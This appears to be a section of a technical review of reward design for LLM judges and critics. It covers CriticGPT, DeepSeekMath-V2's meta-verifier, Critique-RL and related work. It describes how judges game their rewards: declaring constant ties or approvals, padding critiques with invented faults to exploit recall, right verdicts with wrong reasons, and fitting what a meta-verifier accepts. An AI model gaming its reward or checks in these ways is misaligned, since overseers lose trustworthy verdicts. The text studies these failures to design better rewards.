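All three alternatives rank the monitor above constant approval. They are easiest to use for choosing between versions of a judge. Macro-F1 and the Matthews correlation are harder to use as rewards because they describe a whole set of verdicts, and each verdict's contribution depends on the judge's other verdicts. They also don't specify how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, so the version with the highest score may still have the wrong threshold for its job.

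### Rewards for consistency in judges that compare answers

A judge that compares two answers can also collapse by always choosing the answer in a particular position. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly position affects existing judges. They showed each judge 500 pairs with the better answer first, then swapped the answers and counted how many of its correct verdicts became wrong. The share was 52.8% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, an old OpenAI model, 45.8% for Qwen3-8B and 7.9% for DeepSeek-R1.

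A consistency reward is meant to remove this dependence on order, and its effect varies with what the judge must do to earn it. The table compares three possible rewards on pairs in which one answer is better, with each pair shown in both orders. The numbers are averages, with a maximum of 1.

| Judge's behaviour | Correct verdict, each order scored separately | Same verdict on the answers in both orders | Correct verdict in both orders |
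|---|---|---|---|
| Always chooses the first answer | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Always says "tie" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Guesses between the two answers | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Always chooses the longer answer | share of pairs in which it is better | 1 | share of pairs in which it is better |

The middle reward is the dangerous one, because a judge can earn all of it by always declaring a tie. Even when consistency is only measured and not rewarded, it is hard to interpret if ties are allowed. *mimeo* (2026) points out that the level expected by chance depends on how often the judge uses each verdict. A judge that answers at random, says "tie" 10% of the time and splits its other verdicts equally will agree with itself on 41.5% of swapped pairs. If it says "tie" 80% of the time, this rises to 66%.

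*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues at Meta, 2025) uses the reward in the last column. The judge gets a reward of 1 only if it chooses the better answer in both orders, so it gets nothing for always picking the same position or always declaring a tie. The team trained it on 22,000 pairs and put both orders of each pair in the same batch. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, their larger judge was right in both orders on 60.0% of pairs, compared with 48.6% for the model they started from. This comparison covers the whole training method, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the consistency reward.

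A judge that always chooses the first answer learns nothing if training compares its outputs for only one order of a pair, because they all get the same reward. *J4R* (2025) treats the two orders as equivalent starting points in its version of GRPO. Comparing outputs across both orders would help such a judge, because the first answer is correct in one order and wrong in the other, so the rewards differ. The *J4R* prompt also does not offer a tie as an option.

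*FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a "consistency reward" meant to make a judge's scores for single answers agree with its choices between two answers. For a comparison, the judge earns 2 if its verdict matches the reference scores, and a verdict of "tie" earns this only if the scores are equal. Ties make up 3.9% of the sampled data, so with that mix a judge that always said "tie" would earn about 4% of the maximum. One that always chose the first answer would earn about 47%, much the same as guessing. The reward for scoring a single answer falls by 1 for each point of error, so a judge that always gave the most common score would earn the full reward when it was right and half when it was off by one point. An earlier stage of training deals with answer order separately, by teaching the judge to prefer judgments that aren't swayed by order, length or format.

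The finished judge's scores and choices agreed on 65.5% of items in the researchers' own test, compared with 60.6% for the model they started with. When they left out the training stage with the consistency reward, the judge's agreement with the reference verdicts on that test fell from 71.5% to 68.9%. Macro-F1 fell much further, from 67.6 to 59.7, which suggests that the judge mainly got worse at a less common verdict, probably "tie".

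Consistency rewards also fail to penalize a judge that always chooses the longer answer, as the last row of the table shows, because its verdict stays the same when the answers are swapped. If longer answers are usually better in the training data, this judge will also earn most of the reward for being correct in both orders. Auto-J, a judge that Zhou and colleagues tested, changed only 15.5% of its correct verdicts when they swapped the answers, but 73.8% when they rewrote the answers to make the worse one longer.

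### Which way existing judges lean

Researchers have measured biases in both directions in existing judges. In the three studies below, the researchers prompted general-purpose models to act as judges without training them for the task. The studies do not show that a reward caused any of these biases.

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, found that language models judging feedback on code leaned strongly towards approving it. They had 14 models write feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs written by students. The same models then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models. The researchers had added five of these six to an existing dataset, and they estimate that labelling the feedback from those five took 200 hours. Most of the judges recognized more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of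 the invalid. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception, recognizing 53.5% of the invalid feedback and 83.8% of the valid.

Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so the bias toward approval hardly affected accuracy. A judge that correctly identified exactly 96% of the valid feedback and 25% of the invalid feedback would be 90.7% accurate, while one that approved everything would be 92.5% accurate.

Taking a majority vote of all 14 judges didn't remove their shared bias, and the vote caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues raised this to 30.9% by rejecting feedback whenever at least four judges called it invalid, while still accepting 95.5% of the valid feedback. This method adjusts the flagging threshold after the judges have given their verdicts, and the researchers needed human labels to find that four was the best number.

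The examples in a prompt can also bias a judge toward one verdict. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) gave a small judge, Llama-3.1-8B, four worked examples with verdicts and varied how many were approvals. Each time, the judge assessed the same answers to questions about videos, 200 from each of two datasets, so only the prompt could change its verdicts.

| Approvals among the four examples | Judge's approval rate, first dataset (people: 56.5%) | Judge's approval rate, second dataset (people: 63.5%) |
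|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| 2 (two different sets of examples) | 55.5% and 55.0% | 61.5% and 66.0% |
| 3 | 86.0% | 83.0% |

Putting three examples of approval in the judge's prompt raised its approval rate to 29.5 points above the human annotators' rate on the first dataset and 19.5 points above it on the second. Three examples of rejection had almost no effect. With the three approvals, the judge wrongly accepted 66 answers on the first dataset and wrongly rejected 7. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge was already inclined to approve and that the examples of approval strengthened this inclination. The results from the balanced prompts offer little support for this, since the judge approved slightly less often than people did in three of the four cases.

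The evidence for the asymmetry also comes from only one set of examples in each direction, and the set with three approvals contained a different mix of questions. A judge can match the human approval rate without being accurate. With three rejections in its prompt, the judge got 63 of the 200 answers in the first dataset wrong, but its approval rate was within 1.5 points of the human rate because its 33 false acceptances and 30 false rejections nearly cancelled out.

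Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, tested eight models as judges on 624 pairs of a claim and a cited source, all from one long report into which they had deliberately introduced errors. The judges decided whether each source was relevant to the claim and whether it supported the facts. All eight were too strict about relevance, accepting between 42.9% and 72.0% of the sources. The rate in the reference labels, all of which people had reviewed, was 79.3%. On factual support, three judges accepted more than the reference rate of 18.4% and five did not.

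A judge can show this kind of gap without being biased toward rejection. When most items deserve to pass, a judge that wrongly rejects good items at the same rate as it wrongly accepts bad ones will pass too few, because there are more good items to get wrong. With error rates of about 12% on both good and bad sources, a judge would accept 72% of these sources. Equal error rates can't explain the strictest judges, however, and Leung and colleagues report that the judges rarely accepted irrelevant sources but often rejected relevant ones. Part of the strictness may come from the instructions. Judges had to decide whether a relevant source gave "supporting information", so they could reasonably reject one that was on topic but contradicted the claim.

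The study also shows how a common measure can favour a constant answer. Its main score for source relevance is the F1 of the "relevant" class alone, and the eight judges score between 0.700 and 0.908. A judge that called every source relevant would score about 0.885, higher than six of them. Leung and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance. The constant judge would have a kappa of zero, while the real judges score between 0.32 and 0.64.

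## Critics rewarded for the faults they report

A judge can reach the correct verdict for the wrong reasons, and a reward for the verdict alone doesn't discourage this. Reasons matter most for a critic, because people and other models act on the faults it describes. A reward that grows with the number of reported faults encourages long lists that include invented faults. If a second model checks whether the faults are real, the critic can avoid failing by reporting nothing.

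### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

CriticGPT dates from June 2024 and is based on GPT-4. To train it, McAleese and colleagues took answers containing Python code from ChatGPT's training data and paid contractors to insert subtle bugs. The contractors then described each bug as if they had found it in a review. The researchers also asked them to confirm that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs harder to find.

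The same contractor then compared four critiques of the edited answer, three written by models and one assembled from the contractor's own bug descriptions. The contractor rated each critique from 1 to 7 on its overall quality and on several questions, such as whether it mentioned the inserted bug and whether it contained a "fake problem". The instructions favoured accurate, complete and concise critiques that did not nitpick. A reward model, which supplied the critic's reward in training, learned to predict the overall rankings.

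Most of the training answers therefore had a known bug. McAleese and colleagues say that a large majority of the data came from edited answers, although their token counts imply a smaller one, about 7,300 edited answers to 5,700 unedited. They had good reason to insert bugs, because contractors agreed less about which critique was better when there was no known bug to look for. Critics trained only on unedited answers also did much worse on both inserted and naturally occurring bugs.

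After reinforcement learning on such data, CriticGPT's critiques were more precise than ChatGPT's but less complete, at least on bugs that people had found in real answers. By contrast, a model that Bottman and Oblomkov trained only on buggy programs reported bugs everywhere. McAleese and colleagues attribute CriticGPT's lower completeness partly to caution and partly to the smaller amount of computing power used to train it. Compared with a version of ChatGPT trained on a similar scale, CriticGPT was both more precise and more complete. It also learned to leave out several types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs, so the training data influenced which faults it reported.

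The rewards probably explain the difference. In Bottman and Oblomkov's run, calling a program buggy was always correct. CriticGPT could get a lower score for describing the wrong problem in a buggy program, so even with mostly buggy data, not every complaint scored well. But both main test sets contained only answers with known bugs, so these results don't measure how often the critic invents problems in sound code.

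### A payment for each extra comment

McAleese and colleagues wanted more complete critiques, so they added a search that runs when the critic is used and leaves the trained model unchanged. The search forces the critic to quote a passage from the answer and comment on it. It samples four continuations, keeps the two with the highest reward-model scores, forces another quotation from each and continues in this way for four rounds. This produces 28 critiques, and the program picks the one with the highest value of

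`rm_score + LENGTH_MODIFIER * num_highlights`

where `rm_score` is the reward model's score and `num_highlights` is the number of quoted passages.

Suppose a critique with two comments scores 1.0 and another with four comments scores 0.7. The longer one wins if the modifier is above 0.15. The modifier is a bonus for each comment, right or wrong, and works like the flat bonus *k* in the formula for the flagging threshold. But the researchers chose it deliberately and could change it without retraining the critic. They tried four settings, which averaged two to five comments, and normally used the one that averaged four. No setting could produce a clean approval, because every critique in the search contains at least one forced comment.

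The four settings strike different balances between catching more bugs and avoiding nitpicks and invented problems. McAleese and colleagues could not say which setting was best, because finding out would have required a separate round of data collection and training for each one. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's comments produced critiques with fewer invented problems and nitpicks than the critic alone at a similar level of completeness.

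Another experiment used the critic without the search to review answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which were not code. Whenever the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% got similarly poor ratings. The critic evidently found serious problems that people had missed, but the comparison exaggerates how much it helped, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged and its arguments may have swayed some reviewers. About three quarters of its flags did not substantially lower the rating, although some of these may have identified real but minor faults.

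The critiques helped less with difficult programs. The researchers gave contractors pairs of solutions to programming competition problems, one that passed its tests and one that failed. Critiques from an early version of the critic did not significantly improve the contractors' ability to pick the one that passed.

Newer reviewers still face the same compromise. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) compares its own system with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on a set of code changes with known issues. With two of the models tested, Claude Code found 23–29% of the known issues, but only 7–8% of its comments matched one. The paper's own system found 12–20% of the issues, and 25–38% of its comments matched one. The percentages of matching comments may be too low for both systems, since a comment about a real problem missing from the reference list counts as wrong.

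### Rewards for covering known faults

CriticGPT's reward per comment affected only the search. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, used a similar reward during training. Their judge compares two answers, criticizes them and picks the better one. At first they rewarded its critiques for recall, the share of the points in a human critique that the judge's critique also made. The judge learned to write too many criticisms, and its results on separate benchmarks got worse even as its training reward rose.

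A critic rewarded only for recall has no reason to leave a comment out. Suppose a person listed three faults. A critique with three comments, two of which match, has a recall of 67%. One with twelve comments that cover all three faults has a recall of 100%, even though nine of its comments are wrong or irrelevant. The F1 score, which also counts precision, is 0.67 for the short critique and 0.40 for the long one.

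Wang and colleagues switched to an F1 score based on the main arguments in each critique. This worked better, but after long training the judge began repeating the same criticism. They then instructed the model that compared the critiques to check for repetition first. *Sphinx* (2026) describes a related precaution for a code reviewer rewarded for comments that cover items on a checklist. Longer comments are likely to cover more items, so the designers multiplied the reward by a penalty for excessive length.

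Recall had looked like the best measure before training. Wang and colleagues labelled 49 critiques as correct or flawed and tested several ways of recognizing the correct ones. Recall, with Gemini 2.5 Pro making the comparison, agreed with the labels 94% of the time, compared with 92% for the F1 score based on main arguments. Few of those critiques could have been written to exploit recall, because no model had yet been rewarded for it. A designer who chooses a reward by testing it on ordinary critiques may therefore miss how it will fail in training.

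### Correct scores with invented faults

Shao and colleagues had a different problem with the proof judge in DeepSeekMath-V2, published in November 2025. The judge's original reward was 1 minus the distance between its score for a proof and an expert's score, so the faults it reported did not affect the reward.

Suppose an expert gives a proof 0 because its fourth step divides by a number that could be zero. The judge also gives it 0, but cites the second step, which is sound, as the error. The two scores match, so the judge gets the full reward of 1. It would have earned the same for finding the real error, so this reward does nothing to make the judge more likely to report real faults than invented ones. The problem arises only with flawed proofs, because an invented fault in a sound proof normally comes with a lower score, which reduces the reward.

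In some settings, critics often reach the right verdict for bad reasons. Wang and colleagues examined cases in which a model correctly chose the better of two answers, and found that its critique was flawed in 26% of them for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a smaller model trained as a judge. A model choosing between two answers will often be right by luck. The researchers found hardly any such mismatch in solutions to mathematics problems, where a wrong argument rarely leads to the right answer.

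Shao and colleagues closed the loophole with a meta-verifier, a second model that rates the judge's analyses. Experts first rated a set of these analyses 0, 0.5 or 1, according to whether the reported faults were real and justified the judge's score. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train the meta-verifier to predict these ratings. They then trained the judge on the product of three rewards: one for its format, one for the accuracy of its score, and the meta-verifier's rating. If the meta-verifier rejects every reported fault, the judge gets no reward, even when its score is correct.

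The average rating of the judge's analyses on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the judge's scores remained as accurate as before. The meta-verifier that supplied the training reward also gave these ratings, so part of the improvement may come from the judge learning what the meta-verifier accepts. The ratings alone can't show how large that part is.

The quality of the meta-verifier matters. Wang and colleagues asked existing models to assess the same 49 critiques without showing them a human critique. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 73% of them correctly and GPT-5 mini only 49%. When the models could compare the main arguments with those in a human critique, these figures rose to 92% and 86%. A general-purpose model may thus be a poor meta-verifier unless it has expert notes to compare against or has learned from expert ratings, as the one in DeepSeekMath-V2 did.

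For code, another option is to test whether a critique depends on the fault it describes. *CIVER* (2026) trains a model to score a valid critique higher when the fault is present than after it has been repaired. Unrelated edits to the program should not change the score.

### Labelling new proofs automatically

Shao and colleagues also used the meta-verifier to label new proofs for training. For each proof, the judge wrote many independent analyses. Whenever an analysis reported faults, the meta-verifier assessed it several times, and the analysis counted as confirmed if most assessments agreed with it. If enough of the analyses that gave the proof its lowest score were confirmed, the proof got that score as its label. If no reported faults were confirmed, the label was 1. The researchers discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure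 replaced human labelling entirely, and the researchers report that its labels agreed well with expert judgments.

Whether this procedure is more likely to pass a flawed proof or reject a sound one depends on the number of analyses and the number of confirmations required. Suppose the judge analyses each proof 64 times. On a flawed proof, each analysis has a 10% chance of finding the error and having it confirmed. On a sound proof, each has a 2% chance of inventing a fault that the meta-verifier wrongly confirms.

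| Confirmed analyses required | Flawed proofs labelled as flawed | Sound proofs labelled as flawed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 73% |
| 4 | 89% | 4% |

Requiring four confirmations removes most of the wrong labels but leaves many proofs without a label. Only 27% of the sound proofs would have no confirmed fault and so get a label of 1. These invented figures also assume that the analyses make independent mistakes. If the judge and the meta-verifier both tend to misread the same step, false confirmations will cluster, and requiring more confirmations will help less.

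### Which verdict the check favours

When the meta-verifier's rating is part of the judge's reward, the effect on the verdict is easier to work out. The calculation here is an inference from the reward and doesn't appear in the paper. Suppose there are only two verdicts, and a wrong one earns nothing. A correct flag keeps a share *m* of its reward on average after the meta-verifier has assessed the reasons, and a correct approval keeps a share *n*. If the probability of a fault is *p*, a flag earns *pm* on average and an approval earns (1 − *p*)*n*. Flagging is better when

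*p* > *n* / (*m* + *n*).

If *m* is 0.6 and *n* is 1, the threshold is 1/1.6, or 0.625. A judge that thinks a fault is 60% likely would then do better to approve, although a reward for the verdict alone would favour flagging. This lean towards approving comes from the difference between *m* and *n*, since the threshold would be one half if both were 0.6.

The instructions for the meta-verifier in DeepSeekMath-V2 put *n* close to 1 by telling it to accept an analysis that reports no faults as reasonable, "even if there are obvious errors" in the proof. An approval can still lose half its rating if it misdescribes the proof or gives a score that doesn't fit its own analysis. The rule makes sense because the reward for the score already penalizes approving a flawed proof. But it also means that a correct report of a fault must pass a check of its reasoning that a correct approval largely avoids.

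Partial credit strengthens the effect for small errors. Suppose the judge is certain that a proof deserves 0.5 because it leaves out a detail. If it gives 0.5 and describes the gap, it earns *m* on average. If it approves the proof, its score is off by 0.5 but its analysis gets full marks, so it earns 0.5. When *m* is below 0.5, the judge earns more on average by approving the proof than by reporting the gap.

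The same instructions discourage long lists of faults. An analysis gets 1 if all its reported faults are real, 0.5 if only some are, and 0 if none are. If each reported fault independently has an 80% chance of being accepted, reporting one or two gives an average rating of 0.8, but reporting five gives only 0.66. The meta-verifier gives no credit for extra faults, so the judge does best to report only the ones it is surest of. CriticGPT, by contrast, was rewarded for each extra comment.

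Standard GRPO removes little of the bias towards approval. Dividing by the standard deviation corrects for unequal rewards only when all correct flags on an item receive the same reward, and here some pass the check while others fail. With *m* = 0.6 and large groups in which half the verdicts are flags, the threshold is still about 0.60.

The size of *m* also depends on how the checking model handles faults it can neither confirm nor rule out. The filter in *OpenCodeReview* removes a comment only if the code change directly contradicts it. A reward that used a rule like this would keep *m* high for correct flags but let more invented faults through. A meta-verifier that required proof would let fewer invented faults through but lower *m* for correct flags.

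### A judge that explains only its rejections

*OmniVerifier-M1* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter condition for rewarding correct rejections than correct approvals. Its judge decides whether an image matches a written description, and if it rejects the image, it must also draw a box around the part that is wrong. A correct approval earns the full accuracy reward, but a correct rejection earns it only if the area shared by the judge's box and the reference box is at least 60% of the area they cover together.

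The researchers tested how often two models located the fault in 400 mismatched images. The average success rates give a rough estimate of *m*, and with *n* = 1 they imply the thresholds below.

| Model | Faults located before this training | Implied threshold | Faults located after this training | Implied threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniVerifier-7B | 28% | 0.78 | 52% | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 35% | 0.74 | 64% | 0.61 |

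At the start of training, Qwen3-VL-8B would have done better to approve an image unless it was about 74% sure of a mismatch. This bias toward approval should weaken as the model gets better at locating faults, but some of it remains after training.

Zhang and colleagues compared this joint reward with a version that separates the two tasks. In the separate version, the judge earns the same reward for either kind of correct verdict, whatever box it draws. It also trains on a second copy of the mismatched images, for which the reward depends only on the box. Separating the tasks raised accuracy on an image-checking benchmark from 67.1% to 68.0% for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 66.1% to 66.8% for OmniVerifier-7B. The advantage remained when both versions used the same batch size.

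Their explanation is that, under the joint reward, the judge learns where the fault is only when its verdict is right, which makes the updates sparse and noisy. Removing the extra condition on rejections should also bring the threshold back to one half. Overall accuracy can't separate these two effects, so the experiment doesn't establish that the joint version approved too much.

Using boxes instead of written reasons avoids a second language model that a judge might learn to fool. The two kinds of reason led to almost the same accuracy, and checking a box took about a thousandth of the time. But a box is a weaker explanation, because a judge that pointed to the right object but misunderstood what was wrong with it would still pass.

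### Evidence on the predicted lean

The most direct test, *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), does not show the predicted bias towards approval. Kong, Wu and colleagues built a set of 888 model-written proofs with expert notes on the errors, and compared two ways of scoring a judge. One counts only whether the verdict is right. In the other, a meta-verifier that sees the expert notes gives full marks to any correct approval and 1, 0.75 or 0.5 to a correct rejection, depending on how well the reported errors match the notes.

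Checking the reasons lowered the scores for rejections but barely changed those for approvals. For GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, the score on flawed proofs fell from 73.3 to 55.1, while the score on valid proofs stayed at 78.9. This model's correct rejections kept about 75% of their value and its correct approvals kept all of it, which implies a threshold of 0.57.

Kong and colleagues then trained a judge with each kind of reward. The starting model had kept about 79% of the value of its rejections, so the predicted threshold was about 0.56, only slightly above one half. The table shows the results on 94 proofs held out from training, scored only on whether the verdict was right.

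| Version of the judge | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 76.1% | 51.6% |
| Reward for the verdict only | 65.5% | 67.3% |
| Reward for the verdict and reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% |
| With more expert-labelled proofs | 56.8% | 79.8% |
| With added valid proofs | 81.4% | 77.0% |

With the reward that included reasons, the judge rejected more flawed proofs and accepted no fewer valid ones. With so few proofs, a difference of five points is only a handful of verdicts. Still, the result suggests that learning to find the real error can improve a judge enough to hide a small shift in its threshold. Every correct rejection also earned at least 0.5, which kept the predicted shift small. A reward like the joint one in OmniVerifier-M1, which gives nothing for a correct rejection with poor reasons, would be a harder test.

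The mix of training items had a much larger effect than the check on reasons. The additional expert-labelled proofs were mostly flawed, and the share of valid proofs that the judge accepted fell by nine points. The researchers then repaired flawed proofs using the experts' suggestions and added about 1,200 of the repaired proofs as valid examples, which raised acceptance by almost 25 points. Their final system ran the judge eight times and accepted a proof only if every run accepted it. It rejected 85.0% of flawed proofs and accepted 79.4% of valid ones.

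A check that makes it harder to earn reward for flagging faults can also be useful when most training items are faulty. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) describes a judge of computer programs trained on a set that was 85% faulty programs. When the reward depended only on the verdict, it rose during training while accuracy on separate programs stayed between 56% and 58%, probably because the judge was learning to guess the more common verdict. Under the full reward, the judge gets most of the credit for a rejection only by supplying a valid input that makes the program fail, except when the program doesn't compile, so rejecting every program without examining it earns much less.

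The same work tested a penalty of 0.5 for approving a faulty program. On the harder problems, the share of approved programs that were sound rose from 77.8% to 81.0%, but the judge approved only 62.9% of all the sound programs, down from 76.7%. This is the expected direction. In a simplified version of such a reward, a correct approval earns 1, a correct flag earns *m* on average and a miss costs λ, so the threshold is

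1 / (1 + *m* + λ).

With *m* = 0.6, a penalty of 0.5 lowers it from 0.625 to 0.48. A penalty of 1 − *m*, here 0.4, would put it at exactly 0.5.

However, a fixed penalty stops being correct when the judge improves. For Qwen3-VL-8B, *m* rose from about 0.35 to 0.64 under the joint reward. A penalty of 0.65 would have offset the lean at the start, but by the end it would have lowered the threshold to 0.44, and the judge would have flagged too readily. Separate rewards for verdicts and reasons avoid this problem because changes in *m* no longer affect the verdict. But a bad reason is not penalized on items scored only for their verdict, so the judge has to apply what it learns from the other items. This seems to have worked in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, where Qwen3-VL-8B located 75% of the faults after separate training, compared with 64% after joint training.

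## Critics rewarded for how much the revised answer improves

Designers can reward a critic without training a meta-verifier to recognize good critiques. They give the critique to the model that wrote the answer, let that model revise, and reward the critic according to the result. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a critic of computer programs this way in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*. The critic earned 1 if the revised program passed all its tests and 0 otherwise. Training did not update the model that wrote and revised the programs.

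Rewarding critics for how much the revised answer improves appeals to designers because nobody has to grade the critiques. For example, running tests on a program is much easier than deciding whether a comment about it is insightful. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025), which rewards critiques according to preferences between revised answers, says this removes "the need for direct critique quality assessment". The revised answer also shows whether the advice was useful, which a correct verdict does not. In *RefCritic* (2025), Tang, Xiang and colleagues trained a critic by imitation to judge answers to competition mathematics problems. Its verdicts were right 80.6% of the time, but its comments raised the share of problems solved only from 14.4% to 15.0%.

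After reinforcement learning, Xie and colleagues' critic raised the success rate on a set of hard programming problems from 7.88% on the first attempt to 11.76% after revision. When the critic had learned only by imitation, revision repaired failing programs for 3.52% of the problems and spoiled working programs for 3.03%. Reinforcement learning changed those figures to 4.73% and 0.85%. Nearly two thirds of the improvement over the imitation-trained critic came from spoiling fewer working programs. A critic can achieve that by recognizing working programs better or simply by flagging fewer programs, and the success rate alone doesn't distinguish the two.

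### Three rewards and two opposite leans

In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried three rewards for a critic and tracked its verdicts as well as the revised answers. They used Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each critique contained a verdict on the answer and advice for improving it, and a frozen model then revised the answer.

| Reward | Wrong answer repaired | Wrong answer still wrong | Right answer kept | Right answer spoiled |
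|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness after revision | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Change in correctness | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Extra weight on repairs | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

With the first two rewards, revision spoiled fewer right answers but was hardly better at repairing wrong ones. The critics were too ready to leave answers alone. The third reward led to more repairs but did not much reduce the number of spoiled answers. Each reward made the critic better at judging one class of answers, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other. Xi and colleagues suggest this happened because all three rewards depend on the revised answer and not on whether the critic judged the original correctly. That could explain why the verdicts did not improve overall, but not why the third reward had the opposite effect from the first two.

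The formula for the flagging threshold offers an explanation. The calculation below is not in the paper, and it assumes that an approved answer stays unchanged. Let *q* be the chance that a flag leads to the repair of a wrong answer, and *h* the chance that it leads to the spoiling of a right one. Under the first reward, flagging a wrong answer earns *q* on average and approving it earns nothing. Flagging a right answer earns 1 − *h*, and approving it earns 1. If *p* is the probability that the answer is wrong, flagging is better when *pq* is greater than (1 − *p*)*h*, or

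*p* > *h* / (*q* + *h*).

The second reward has the same threshold. It only subtracts 1 whenever the original answer was right, and the critic's verdict can't change that. The third reward makes keeping a right answer worth 0.2 instead of 1, so the threshold becomes

*p* > 0.2*h* / (*q* + 0.2*h*).

If *q* is 0.2 and *h* is 0.4, the threshold is 0.67 for the first two rewards and 0.29 for the third. In the paper's main tests, the 3B model got about 34% of the GSM8K questions wrong on its first attempt. At that rate, a critic that couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones would do best to approve everything under the first two rewards and flag everything under the third.

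Both leans, measured relative to a threshold of one half, appear only if *h* is between *q* and 5*q*, so measuring *q* and *h* would test the explanation. In practice, the reviser may also change an approved answer. The formula still works if *q* is how much more often a flag leads to a repair than an approval does, and *h* is the same difference for spoiled answers.

Whether the rewards lean in opposite directions also depends on the training method. Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Since each of these rewards takes only two values for any one answer, that division would cancel the difference between 1 and 0.2, and all three rewards would produce the same updates. Xi and colleagues name RLOO as their base algorithm, which compares each output's reward with the average of the others but skips this division.

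### How the reviser changes the threshold

Under the first reward, a false alarm lowers the critic's reward by *h* on average, however much harm it would do elsewhere. If the reviser learns to ignore bad advice and *h* falls to 0.02, the threshold drops to 0.09 with *q* still at 0.2. The critic can then invent faults in sound answers and lose almost no reward. Rewarding the revised answer therefore does not always make a critic cautious.

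The threshold can also be very high. With Xie and colleagues' imitation-trained critic, revision broke about 38% of the working programs and fixed about 4% of the faulty ones. If that critic flagged both kinds equally often, *h* was about ten times *q* and the threshold was about 0.91. About 92% of the programs were faulty, so even flagging every program would have brought only a small gain.

A threshold of 0.67 or 0.91 is correct if the only aim is to get as many right final answers as possible from this reviser, because the critic should then approve whenever a comment is likely to do more harm than good. The threshold becomes a problem when someone also uses the verdict for another purpose, such as blocking an action or labelling training data.

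But the threshold can't fully explain the poor results in Xi and colleagues' experiment. Even under the first reward, a critic that distinguished right answers from wrong ones would earn more than one that approved everything. Another cause may be that the reward is a noisy signal of whether the verdict was right. With *q* at 0.2, four out of five flags on wrong answers earn nothing because the revision fails. In a separate test, Xi and colleagues told the critics which answers were wrong, and the revised answers improved for all the critics they compared.

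A critic that avoids making correct answers wrong can still suggest large changes. Xie and colleagues measured how similar revised programs were to the originals, with lower scores meaning bigger revisions. The average score was 0.313 with their trained critic and 0.482 when the model criticized its own work.

When answers have graded scores, the way the reward measures improvement affects how much risk the critic should take. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, reward a critic with

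ln[(1 − *s*<sub>0</sub> + η) / (1 − *s*<sub>1</sub> + η)],

where *s*<sub>0</sub> and *s*<sub>1</sub> are the scores before and after revision, up to a maximum of 1, and η is a small constant. They chose this formula so that the critic would look for subtle flaws in nearly correct work. Suppose η is 0.05 and a comment on an answer scoring 0.9 will either raise it to 1 or lower it to 0.5. If the reward were the plain difference in scores, the comment would be worth making only if its chance of success was above 80%. With the logarithm, 54% is enough. The critic also sees the original score, so it doesn't have to work out for itself how good the answer is.

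### Rewarding correct verdicts first

Xi and colleagues' remedy has two stages. In the first, the critic earns 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and the revised answer doesn't count. In the second, the reward is

correctness after revision + β × correctness of the verdict,

with a penalty for drifting from the critic that came out of the first stage. Keeping the verdict reward moves the threshold towards one half. By the same calculation as before, it is now

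(*h* + β) / (*q* + *h* + 2β).

The paper's main text gives β as 0.2, but an appendix gives it as 0.9. With *q* = 0.2 and *h* = 0.4, the first value lowers the threshold from 0.67 to 0.60, and the second lowers it to 0.54.

For the larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, the paper reports average gains of 9.02 percentage points on three sets of problems like those used in training and 5.70 points on two other sets, compared with the same model answering alone, with no critic and no revision. Any reasonable critic would therefore have produced much of the gain. Compared with a critic trained by Xie and colleagues' method, which rewards only the revised answer, the average advantage is 3.9 points on the first three sets and about 2.5 on the other two. The difference in verdict accuracy was larger on MATH, a set of harder problems, where the two-stage critic judged 85.2% of the answers correctly and the other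 critic 71.4%.

Further tests with the 3B model support keeping the verdict reward in the second stage. The table shows results on MATH and AQuA, a set of multiple-choice problems.

| Training | Right after revision, MATH | Correct verdicts, MATH | Right after revision, AQuA | Correct verdicts, AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages | 48.6% | 82.8% | 56.7% | 69.9% |
| First stage only | 45.9% | 78.7% | 54.7% | 68.2% |
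| Second stage only | 47.6% | 79.7% | 53.9% | 66.5% |
| Both, but no verdict reward or drift penalty in the second | 47.3% | 77.7% | 53.5% | 61.6% |

Small differences in these results may be due to chance. When Xi and colleagues rewarded the critic for the change in correctness instead of correctness after revision, the share of right answers on AQuA fell by 2.8 points. Yet the two rewards differ only by the correctness of the original answer, which the critique can't affect, so on average they push the critic in the same direction.

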